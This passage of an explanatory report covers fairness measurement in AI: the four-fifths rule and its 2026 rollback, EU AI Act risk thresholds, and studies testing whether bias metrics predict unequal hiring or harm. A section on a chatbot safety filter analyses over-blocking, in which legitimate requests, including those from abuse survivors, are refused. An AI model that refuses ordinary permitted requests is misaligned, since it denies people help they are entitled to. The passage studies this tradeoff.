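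The result can depend on whether the evaluator compares acceptances or rejections. If a company accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, well above the threshold. But the company rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. When a system approves nearly everyone and harms the few it rejects, comparing only acceptance rates can miss a large disparity.

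Whether a measurement counts as a hazard can also depend on which stage of a process the evaluator examines. Under the Guidelines, agencies will usually not pursue a single component, such as a test, if the whole process has no adverse impact. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency had used a written exam as the first step in promoting people to supervisor. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%), a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates. The Court held that Black employees who had failed the exam could still challenge it, because the law protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not help them.

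### Whether the rule is still in force

Federal agencies are dismantling the Guidelines. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The office objected that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of whether the employers likely intended those effects. The opinion describes the Guidelines as still in effect.

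The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from civil service regulations, effective 31 July, and that the Department of Labor scheduled its version for federal contractors to be removed on 26 October. On 16 October, the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the EEOC's version, which probably include the 80% rule. The agency planned to finish in November 2026 and put the change into effect in January 2027, but the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are aspirational. Until a final rule is published and takes effect, the EEOC's version formally remains in place for private employers.

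In practice, the federal government had already stopped relying on disparate impact. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the EEOC no longer enforces claims based on it, and the agency's June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination.

The 80% rule was always guidance. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that Title VII allows it to issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Withdrawing the rule would not change Title VII, so workers could still sue over unjustified disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws, and New Jersey and Illinois have adopted rules that address AI in employment. The ratio may remain useful as evidence even where disparate impact theory has lost favour. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement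 of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out that a large disparity an employer cannot explain can also serve as circumstantial evidence of intent.

Evaluators can still use 0.80 as a convention, but a ratio of 0.82 does not justify calling a hiring tool "compliant" in an audit report, and did not before 2026 either. Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI* summarises 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools, in which the EEOC warned that it might not consider meeting the four-fifths rule enough to show that a procedure was lawful.

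### Moving the threshold of a safety filter

Some thresholds are settings inside a system, and changing them affects people. Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot that scores each draft answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The chatbot withholds any answer that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the company tests the filter on 10,000 requests. Human reviewers judge 200 of the draft answers harmful and the other 9,800 to be answers to legitimate requests. These counts are invented.

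| Threshold | Harmful answers let through | Legitimate requests blocked | Extra legitimate requests blocked for each further harmful answer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 49 | – |
| 0.7 | 40 | 196 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 490 | 14.7 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1,470 | 98 |

Lowering the threshold always stops more harmful answers, but each additional one stopped means blocking more legitimate requests as the threshold falls. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 stops 40 more harmful answers and blocks 147 more legitimate requests, or 3.7 for each harmful answer. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 stops only 10 more harmful answers and blocks 980 more legitimate requests, or 98 for each.

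The best row depends on how many blocked requests the company considers as bad as one harmful answer, which the test results don't measure. If the number is 10, the best choice is 0.7. At 50 it is 0.5, and at 200 it is 0.3. A company that picks 0.5 implicitly values one harmful answer at between 15 and 98 blocked requests.

The content of the harmful answers also matters. In the table, an insulting joke and instructions for poisoning someone each count as one harmful answer. The company could set a low threshold for instructions that endanger life and a higher one for rudeness, but it would then have to make the same judgement for each category.

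The two kinds of error also affect different people. If the chatbot explains how to secretly track someone's phone, the victim may be a woman who has never used the product and had no say in how the company set the filter. Blocking a legitimate question hurts the user who asked it, and the filter will block some users much more often than others.

For example, 800 of the 9,800 legitimate requests might come from people asking about abuse they have suffered, in words similar to an abuser's. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter could block 240 of these (30%) and 250 of the other 9,000 (about 3%). A company might find the overall rate of 5% acceptable, but nearly a third of the people asking about abuse would get no answer. A limit on the overall rate would not prevent this, so the company would need a separate limit for groups especially likely to be blocked, and would have to decide which groups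 to check.

The company has its own interests in where it sets the filter's threshold. A harmful answer may lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story, while a person whose question the filter blocks may leave. The company could set the filter too strictly if it worries about publicity, or too leniently if it worries about losing customers. People outside the company can challenge the choice only if they know the threshold and both error rates.

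### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select them for jobs. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also consider information from monitoring after release.

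Under the article, the remaining risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall remaining risk must both be judged acceptable after the provider has taken its measures. These two requirements resemble criteria. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it does not define "hazard" or set a level at which risk becomes acceptable.

The other requirement is that providers test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. Because the thresholds must be set in advance, a provider cannot see a result of 0.76 and then choose 0.75 as its limit. The Act does not explain "probabilistic", but one plausible reading is that a threshold should allow for uncertainty in the test.

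The chatbot filter can illustrate this reading, although a chatbot is not necessarily a high-risk system. Suppose the company commits in advance to showing, with 95% confidence, that the filter misses fewer than 10% of harmful answers. With 200 harmful answers in the test, the filter could miss at most 12 and pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The 0.5 setting, with 20 misses, would fail, and the 0.3 setting, with 10 misses, would pass. The company would still have to decide whether blocking 1,470 legitimate requests was acceptable.

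These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows a standard the Commission has accepted will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The draft on risk management is prEN 18228. The Commission asked for a process that providers can apply to any high-risk system, from exam scoring to border control. It did not ask for a catalogue of hazards or for limits on measures such as differences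 in approval rates. On accuracy, it asked for ways to measure systems against defined levels only where justified for particular kinds of system.

Providers should therefore expect the standards to help more with the procedure than with the numbers. For medical devices, ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. An auditor can check whether a manufacturer set its criteria in advance and followed them, but two manufacturers can follow the standard and accept different levels of risk.

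### Fixed thresholds and thresholds set by context

A common threshold makes results comparable. If two vendors of hiring software each declare their product fair, but one requires a ratio of 0.80 and the other requires 0.90, a buyer learns little from the declarations. A common threshold also makes it easier to hold a company to account, because the company cannot relax the criterion after a bad result. It takes little work to apply, which helps regulators and outside auditors with few staff.

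Rismani and colleagues counter that thresholds inherently depend on context, including the application, its users and how much risk they tolerate. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, add that affected communities can hold conflicting ideas of fairness and that many fairness measures are incompatible with one another. They propose that evaluators first write down the benefit or harm at stake, the factors that could justify treating people differently, and the factors that should make no difference. People who are alike in the justifying factors should then have the same prospects, whatever their race or gender.

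A paid subscription might justify longer chatbot answers about cooking, but many people would reject it as a reason to give non-subscribers worse advice about chest pain. A single limit on differences in answer quality would treat the two cases alike. However, the framework of Truong and colleagues does not resolve disagreements over which factors justify a difference, and an evaluator applying its requirement of equal prospects must still decide how large a measured difference has to be before it matters.

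A fixed number can also distort behaviour. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the threat of liability for disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is the 2009 Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others. The Court ruled against the city, which had no strong basis for believing it would have lost such a lawsuit.

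The case supports the office's point that a disparity can lead an employer to make a bad decision even when it would not have been liable. But it also shows the danger of treating a disparity as proof of liability. Under the Guidelines, the city could have defended the exam by showing that it was a valid test of skills the job required. Employers would feel less pressure to adjust results if they could rely on that defence, and more if validating an exam cost more than adjusting its results.

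Several existing approaches combine a fixed rule with judgement about the context. The Guidelines use a fixed ratio to decide when an employer should investigate, and evidence about the particular job to decide whether the procedure is justified. Under Article 9, the provider chooses a threshold for the intended purpose but must do so before testing. Rismani and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose what behaviour they regard as unacceptable for the attribute they measure. Disclosure would let customers and regulators see when a threshold is lenient, although it would not make the threshold stricter.

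A criterion can also compare a system with its alternatives. Under Title VII, an employer that has justified a selection procedure can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective one with less disparate impact. Suppose a developer trains two hiring models that predict job performance equally well, one with a ratio of 0.82 and the other with 0.93. Both pass the 80% rule, but choosing the first causes a disparity that the developer could have avoided without making the predictions less accurate. The EEOC noted in its 2023 guidance that developing an algorithm may produce several comparably effective versions, and that failing to adopt a less discriminatory one could lead to liability. An outsider can make this comparison only if the developer keeps the rejected versions and their test results.

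## Statistical tests of whether bias measures predict unequal decisions

A developer who chooses a hiring model with a ratio of 0.93 over one with 0.82 assumes that the model with the better test result will make more equal decisions once employers use it. Researchers can check such an assumption by testing the measure's predictive validity. They calculate the measure for many systems and compare each value with how unequally that system treats people in some task. If the measure has predictive validity, systems with worse values should produce larger gaps between groups.

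The usual summary is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation describes how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's describes how similar the systems' ranking by the measure is to their ranking by the gap. When either is near 0, knowing the measure's value hardly helps predict the gap. Squaring Pearson's correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and only 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

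### Bias inside a model and bias in a task

*Intrinsic* measures describe a model's internal representations. The best-known example is the word embedding association test (WEAT), which compares how closely a model associates sets of words. *Extrinsic* measures describe how a system behaves when it performs a task.

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) uses a program that filters job applications to illustrate the difference between measuring a model's decisions and measuring its associations. Suppose the program accepts 80 of 100 qualified men and 60 of 100 qualified women, and so rejects twice as many qualified women as men. If an evaluator finds instead that the model associates male names with careers and female names with family, that finding doesn't show who will be harmed or what they will lose.

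Intrinsic measures are nevertheless popular because they are easy to calculate. An evaluator needs only the model and some lists of words, whereas an extrinsic measure requires a working system and test data that identify the groups. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) counted 34 papers from major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. Many researchers also tried to make applications fairer by removing bias from word embeddings. This works only if reducing bias in the embedding also reduces bias in the application, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed that it does.

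### Experiments with word embeddings

Language models have largely replaced the simple embeddings used in these experiments, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But embeddings take little compute to train, so researchers could deliberately vary the amount of bias and observe the effect on the task, which is often not possible in tests on large models.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT value, built a system that used it and measured the system's bias. They then made the embedding more or less biased and repeated the measurements. One method changed the training text, for example by removing some of the sentences that pair "she" with "housekeeper". Another changed the finished embedding by moving such words closer together or further apart.

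The researchers tested two tasks. In *coreference resolution*, a system works out whom a word such as "he" refers to. The test sentences come in pairs. In one pair, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" has too many clients. The pronoun refers to the physician both times, so a system that is right more often with "he" across such pairs is biased. In *hate speech detection*, a system flags abusive tweets, and they compared its performance on tweets aimed at men and at women. They also ran a Spanish version that included abuse of migrants.

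They measured performance on each task by precision, the share of a system's flags or links that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

No relationship held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. Only coreference with word2vec, a common type of embedding, showed a moderate positive correlation between WEAT and the gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText, which builds words from fragments, the same task showed no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the researchers had altered the finished embedding and moderately negative when they had altered the training text, so the two patterns cancelled out in the combined data.

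Even the direction of the bias in the task could depend on the type of embedding, although both types came from the same tweets. Before any alteration, the English hate speech detector built on fastText was 10 percentage points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise for tweets aimed at men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test applications directly. They acknowledged that all their tasks involved classification, so the results might not apply to systems that write text.

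### Why the correlation depends on the data

Orgad and Belinkov showed that whether an intrinsic measure appears to predict bias can depend on the text used to calculate it. They examined models that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. Their intrinsic measure, compression, is how easily another program can extract the person's gender from the model's internal representations. They compared it with a measure of unequal treatment in the occupation task, across models trained in several ways to reduce bias.

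Compression accounted for 56.7% of the variation in unequal treatment when it was calculated on the biographies, but 2.5% when it was calculated on WinoBias, the collection of paired sentences used in the coreference experiments. The occupation models and the measure of unequal treatment were the same in both cases. An evaluator who had only the biographies result might have recommended compression for any task, and one who had only the WinoBias result might have called it useless.

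The measure of bias in the task can also change with the data, because precision depends on how common the true cases are in the test set. Suppose a model recognises 90% of nurses and mistakes 1% of other people for nurses, whatever their gender. The test set contains 100 nurses among 1,000 women and 10 nurses among 1,000 men. For women, the model labels 90 nurses correctly and 9 other people wrongly, so its precision is about 91%. For men, it labels 9 nurses correctly and about 10 other people wrongly, so its precision is about 48%. The precision gap is more than 40 percentage points, even though the model's error rates are the same for men and women.

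Orgad and Belinkov found an effect of this kind in the real biographies. The correlation between the share of women in each profession and the model's precision gap between genders was 0.71 on the original test set. It was −0.89 after they removed biographies so that each profession in the test set had equal numbers of men and women. A researcher could find opposite patterns of bias in the same model, depending on the test set. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets. However, a balanced set no longer resembles the people a real system would encounter, so a company would also want results for its actual applicants.

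In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that one of the WEAT tests in the 2020 experiments concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference sentences concerned occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered the coreference task as close a match to WEAT as possible because both involve common career words. Katô and Miyao replied that an embedding can encode a strong stereotype about school subjects and a weak one about secretaries. A low correlation might then show only that the researchers had measured two different biases.

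They therefore took the WEAT words from the task itself, such as the stereotypically male and female jobs in the coreference sentences. They trained 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and calculated Spearman correlations for each task. The table gives the range of these correlations across both types of embedding and three measures of performance.

| Task | Words taken from the task | Standard WEAT words |
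|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech detection, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference but little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because the coreference task tests which job words a system links to which pronouns, which resembles what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than its individual words, since someone may use a hateful word to report abuse or object to it. They could not confirm this explanation and say that doing so might require more tasks.

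Combining errors into a single score may also hide a relationship. Suppose an embedding associates African-American English more strongly with hateful words, so a detector flags more tweets written in that dialect. The detector will probably flag more harmless tweets, which lowers precision, and catch more abusive ones, which raises recall. F1 combines precision and recall, so it may barely change. This could explain the weak results for F1, but Katô and Miyao also found only weak correlations for precision and recall separately.

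The embedding studies are therefore compatible. A measure can predict bias in a task when it concerns the same words and the same stereotype, and the prediction can disappear when an evaluator applies the measure to other data. For hate speech, matching the words was not enough. The high correlations for coreference are also limited evidence, because Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the word lists with which they later measured them. They showed that changing the association between "physician" and "he" changes both the WEAT value and the system's mistakes, but not that WEAT would rank unaltered embeddings equally well.

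Even a high correlation does not mean that a bias score of zero guarantees equal performance. In the coreference task, the F1 gap was still about 0.1 when embeddings had a WEAT value of 0. An evaluator could use WEAT to identify the less biased of two embeddings and still be wrong to call it unbiased. Katô and Miyao advise against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the task.

### Selecting the best candidates from a group

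An extrinsic measure is closer to a decision, but it may still not measure the decision itself. For example, a language model may score every applicant for one vacancy. The scores are predictions, and the decision is to offer the job to the applicant with the highest score. Evaluators often compare the average scores of two groups, but only the scores near the top affect who gets the job.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether such comparisons predict the *allocation gap*, the difference between groups in the share of candidates who receive a limited opportunity. They measured it in two ways:

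demographic parity gap = share of group A's candidates selected − share of group B's candidates selected

equal opportunity gap = share of group A's qualified candidates selected − share of group B's qualified candidates selected

They compared these gaps with four measures of bias in the scores. The simplest is the average score gap:

average score gap = average score in group A − average score in group B

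Two other measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance, describe how much the two groups' distributions of scores differ. Earth mover's distance is how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. Neither measure shows which group scores higher, so Cyberey and colleagues compared them with the size of the allocation gap and ignored its direction.

The *rank-biserial correlation* uses only the order of the candidates. The evaluator forms every possible pair of one candidate from group A and one from group B, and calculates:

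rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A's candidate ranks higher − share of pairs in which B's candidate ranks higher

The result is 1 if every candidate in group A outranks every candidate in group B, and 0 if the two groups outrank each other equally often. This correlation measures bias in one model's ranking. The researchers then calculated a separate Pearson correlation across many models and groups to see how well the measure predicted unequal selection.

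The researchers tested ten models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. For the résumé task, they used advertisements for a software engineer, an HR specialist, a financial analyst and a retail worker. GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success. The researchers added names typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic men or women, which made eight groups. They asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit and used the probability it assigned to "yes" rather than "no" as the score.

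They then simulated 1,800 rounds of hiring. In each round, they drew one candidate from each of the eight groups and selected the *k* candidates with the highest scores, with *k* from 1 to 5. They compared each of the other seven groups with white men, the reference group, for four jobs and ten models, which gave 280 pairs of bias scores and allocation gaps.

The essay task used opinion pieces on whether students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. The writers were students from ten Asian countries and regions and native English speakers, who served as the reference group. Each model rated the essays from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In each of 1,200 rounds, they drew ten essays and again selected the best. For the equal opportunity gap, they counted an essay as qualified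 if human raters had put it in the top half.

| Measure of bias in the scores | Résumés, demographic parity gap | Résumés, equal opportunity gap | Essays, demographic parity gap | Essays, equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
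| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The values are Pearson correlations. For résumés, the average score gap accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the demographic parity gap, while rank-biserial correlation accounts for about 74%. The average score gap's correlation with the demographic parity gap stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of people selected rose from one to five.

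The average score gap predicted unequal decisions far better for essays than for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues think the likely reason is how the scores were distributed. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but most résumé scores were near the top of the range, with a tail of very low ones. A few low scores can lower a group's average without affecting who is hired, and a tiny difference among the best candidates can decide who is hired while hardly changing the average.

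The choice of measure could also lead a company to pick the wrong model. When the researchers ranked the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, measures other than rank-biserial correlation often ranked more biased models above less biased ones. Their correlation with the allocation gap also varied in strength between groups, and was sometimes positive for one group and negative for another. They all underestimated white women's disadvantage relative to white men. An auditor who relied on these measures might unknowingly protect some groups better than others.

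### Two examples with equal averages

Two groups can have the same average score and still be selected at different rates. In an invented example, four candidates from group A score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and four from group B score 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both averages are 6, so the average score gap is 0. But if an employer selects the top three candidates, it selects 75% of group A and nobody from group B, which is a demographic parity gap of 0.75.

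There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of candidates. Each of the three candidates who scored 8 outranks all four people in group B, which makes 12 pairs in favour of group A. The candidate who scored 0 loses the other four pairs. The rank-biserial correlation is therefore:

12 ÷ 16 − 4 ÷ 16 = 0.50

The demographic parity gap of 0.75 indicates an advantage for group A that the average does not. If everyone except the candidate who scored 0 is qualified, the equal opportunity gap is 1.00, because the employer selected all the qualified candidates in group A and none in group B. If only the three selected candidates are qualified, the employer rejected no qualified candidates, but the demographic parity gap is still 0.75.

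Rank-biserial correlation can fail too. Suppose group A's scores are 9, 9, 3 and 3, and group B's are still 6, 6, 6 and 6. The averages are equal again. The two candidates with 9 win eight pairs and the two with 3 lose eight, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0. Yet if the employer selects two people, both come from group A. The number of places determines who has the advantage:

| Places | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Demographic parity gap | Average score gap | Rank-biserial correlation |
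|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

No single number calculated from these scores could predict all three results without accounting for the number of places. An employer that knows roughly how many people it will hire can simulate the selection and measure the gap directly. Rank-biserial correlation is more useful to a developer that sells the same model to many employers and doesn't know how many people each will hire.

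The strong result for rank-biserial correlation is also partly due to the design of the experiment. Suppose one candidate from each of two groups competes for one place, the higher-ranked candidate gets it, and a coin toss settles ties. Across all possible pairs, the demographic parity gap is then the share that group A wins minus the share that group B wins, which is the formula for rank-biserial correlation. The résumé simulation was similar, with one candidate from each group and, for the figures in the table of correlations, one place. It had eight candidates rather than two, which is one reason the correlation was 0.86 and not 1. The experiment is better evidence against relying on averages than for using rank-biserial correlation in every kind of selection.

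### Simulated decisions are not yet harms

The simulated decisions in Cyberey and colleagues' experiment affected no one. The résumés belonged to invented people, and the essays came from a research collection, so the models' grades had no consequences for the writers. A large simulated gap is a hazard, so predictive validity in this sense connects one measurement of a system to another that is closer to decisions affecting people, but it does not connect either to harm.

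The two quantities also come from the same model scores, so the bias measure was not tested against later outcomes. A stricter test would calculate the measure before an employer adopts a model and compare it with the employer's later hiring decisions. The applicants would differ from those used to calculate the measure, and some would improve their résumés or stop applying once they learned how the system worked.

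A recruiter might also interview several candidates and overrule the model. Cyberey and colleagues accept that final decisions may depend on people. But they cite research in which people relied more on model predictions in unfamiliar fields, and in which risk scores changed people's decisions and worsened racial disparities. Human review could therefore narrow or widen the gap in the scores.

The embedding experiments have the same limit. A precision gap does not show whether a platform removes the tweets that a detector wrongly flags, or whether the people who wrote them stop posting.

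### Tests on newer models

Since 2025, researchers have applied ideas about validity to many more benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025; not the similarly titled review of 791 measures) examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, though this could be as little as an argument that the tasks resembled real work. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which could show whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

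Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether one model is better than another or scored higher because of which questions were chosen. The percentage is approximate, because two reviewers coded 46 of the papers and their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers benchmarks of all kinds, and tests of bias are a small part of them.

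Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. After excluding eight benchmarks with unreliable or nearly identical results, they found that tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly agreed with one another, but tests of bias often did not. Many correlations between bias tests were close to zero or negative.

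Such disagreement limits how well the benchmarks can predict the same outcome. If two measures each have a correlation of *r* with an outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least 2*r*² − 1. Two benchmarks that both predicted unequal hiring as well as rank-biserial correlation did (0.86) would therefore need a correlation of at least 0.48 with each other. If two benchmarks are uncorrelated, at least one of them must have a correlation of about 0.71 or less with any given outcome. Uncorrelated benchmarks could still be useful for different purposes, for instance if one predicted bias in hiring and the other insulting jokes, but a developer could not treat them as interchangeable tests of "bias".

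A benchmark's design affected models' rankings more than the group it asked about. For example, a model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender questions. Similarly, with embeddings, the choice of words or dataset could change the result even when the name of the bias stayed the same.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether individual benchmarks belonged with a different concept. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

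For example, one BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can know. A model that answers "the man" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at detecting missing information. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy can rise without any change in how they would treat applicants. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

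Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender, and compares the predictions across groups. A model that has learned more about existing income inequality may predict larger differences between groups and so get a worse score. Whether this makes the model more dangerous depends on how it is used. The same information could help an economist study unequal pay or lead a lender to repeat the inequality in its loan decisions.

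The results were similar for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released afterwards, so they are not limited to older models. But Desai and colleagues compared rankings of models and did not simulate any decisions. They also did not control for general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Low agreement between bias benchmarks does not prove that all of them are poor, because each may measure a different aspect of bias.

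Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, directly tested whether benchmark scores predict performance on related tasks, though for common sense instead of bias. They compared 23 openly available models on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require similar knowledge, such as interpreting an indirect request. They then used results from five model families to predict the performance of a sixth. They first based the predictions on model size and scores on unrelated tests, then added the commonsense scores to see if the predictions improved.

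The predictions improved consistently for only a few tasks. The clearest gains were in recognising that a character holds a false belief and in judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible, and both tasks resemble the benchmarks in form. For detecting sarcasm, the predictions were worse than assuming that every model would get the average score. Someone using a benchmark to choose a model would often have chosen badly. A model's rank among the 23 differed by an average of six places between a benchmark and a task, and the top three models on a benchmark typically included only about one of the top three on a task.

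Gevers and Daelemans also tested revised versions of the four benchmarks, with problematic questions removed or the original questions reworded. The revisions did not improve the predictions overall. Removing bad questions is worthwhile, but it may not make a test of one skill better at predicting another. The models were older ones with at most 72 billion parameters, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest current systems.

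These studies support the wider pattern from the embedding experiments on newer models. Scores predict results in tasks that closely resemble the test, but a shared label such as "bias" or "common sense" is a poor reason to expect them to predict results in other tasks. The studies do not show whether average score gaps still fail to reveal unequal selection in the latest models, because neither Desai and colleagues nor Gevers and Daelemans repeated the hiring simulation. A newer model might spread its scores more evenly, as the older ones did for essays, which would make the average a better guide to unequal selection. Or it might give nearly every good résumé the same high score, in which case small differences or how the employer breaks ties would decide who gets the job.

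## Experiments on what people experience

Tests of predictive validity use a simulated decision or another score as the outcome, so researchers have to study people to find out whether a hazard harms anyone. Comparing heavy users of a system with people who rarely use it can be misleading. If lonely people talk to chatbots more, heavy users will be lonelier even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

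A randomised experiment avoids this problem by exposing people to the hazard at random. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 people to decide whether they see search results with or without a certain error. The two groups should be similar on average, including in ways nobody has measured. If the people who saw the error feel worse afterwards, by more than chance would explain, the error is the likely cause. Because the researcher creates the hazard, the result does not show how often a real system would produce it.

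### Which errors people regard as stereotypes

*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies on gender stereotypes in smartphone photo search. The object-recognition software behind such a search sometimes detects an object that is not there, so a search for "oven" may return a picture of a woman with no oven in it.

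The first study tested which objects people associate with a gender. The researchers recruited 80 people in the United States, half of them women, and asked them about 80 kinds of object from COCO, a widely used image collection. About 20 people judged each object. For 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men, more than half of those asked said the object was a stereotype. Nobody said this about 18 others, including keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated mistaken keyboard labels on pictures of men as a sign that a model reproduced stereotypes.

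When participants in the second study explained why something was a stereotype, their most common reason (45%) was descriptive, for instance that women often carry handbags. The most common reason for calling a stereotype harmful (40%) was that it excludes people from something, and another 26% of reasons were that it confines them to a role. Participants who agreed that an object was a stereotype could still disagree about why, and about whether it did any harm.

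These judgements also provide a check on *bias amplification*, an existing measure of how much a model exaggerates a link between gender and an object in its data. One version of the measure classed ovens and wine glasses as biased towards men, while participants associated both with women. A developer who reduced the measured bias could therefore make the model link ovens with women more often by mistake. Wang and colleagues later collected judgements on 600 objects from a larger collection, Open Images, and participants called 249 of them stereotypes. For 57% and 61% of these 249 objects, two versions of the measure matched the participants' judgements of which gender the stereotype concerned, only slightly better than chance.

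### Changed minds and hurt feelings

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. *Pragmatic harm* is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. *Experiential harm* is the negative feelings that people report having. A man who comes to think women are less competent may feel fine himself but harm the women he later works with. Strictly, then, pragmatic harm is a change in the viewer that may lead to harm for someone else.

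To test for pragmatic harm, the researchers randomly assigned 600 people to three versions of a search page, each with five correct pictures and three errors:

- In the *stereotype-reinforcing* version, the search was for "oven" and the errors were pictures of women.
- In the *stereotype-violating* version, the search was the same but the errors were pictures of men.
- In the *neutral* version, the pictures were the same as in the reinforcing version, but the search was for "bowl".

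Every picture with an oven also contained a bowl, so making the neutral version only required changing the search word. Other participants saw pages about hair dryers, with toothbrushes as the neutral object.

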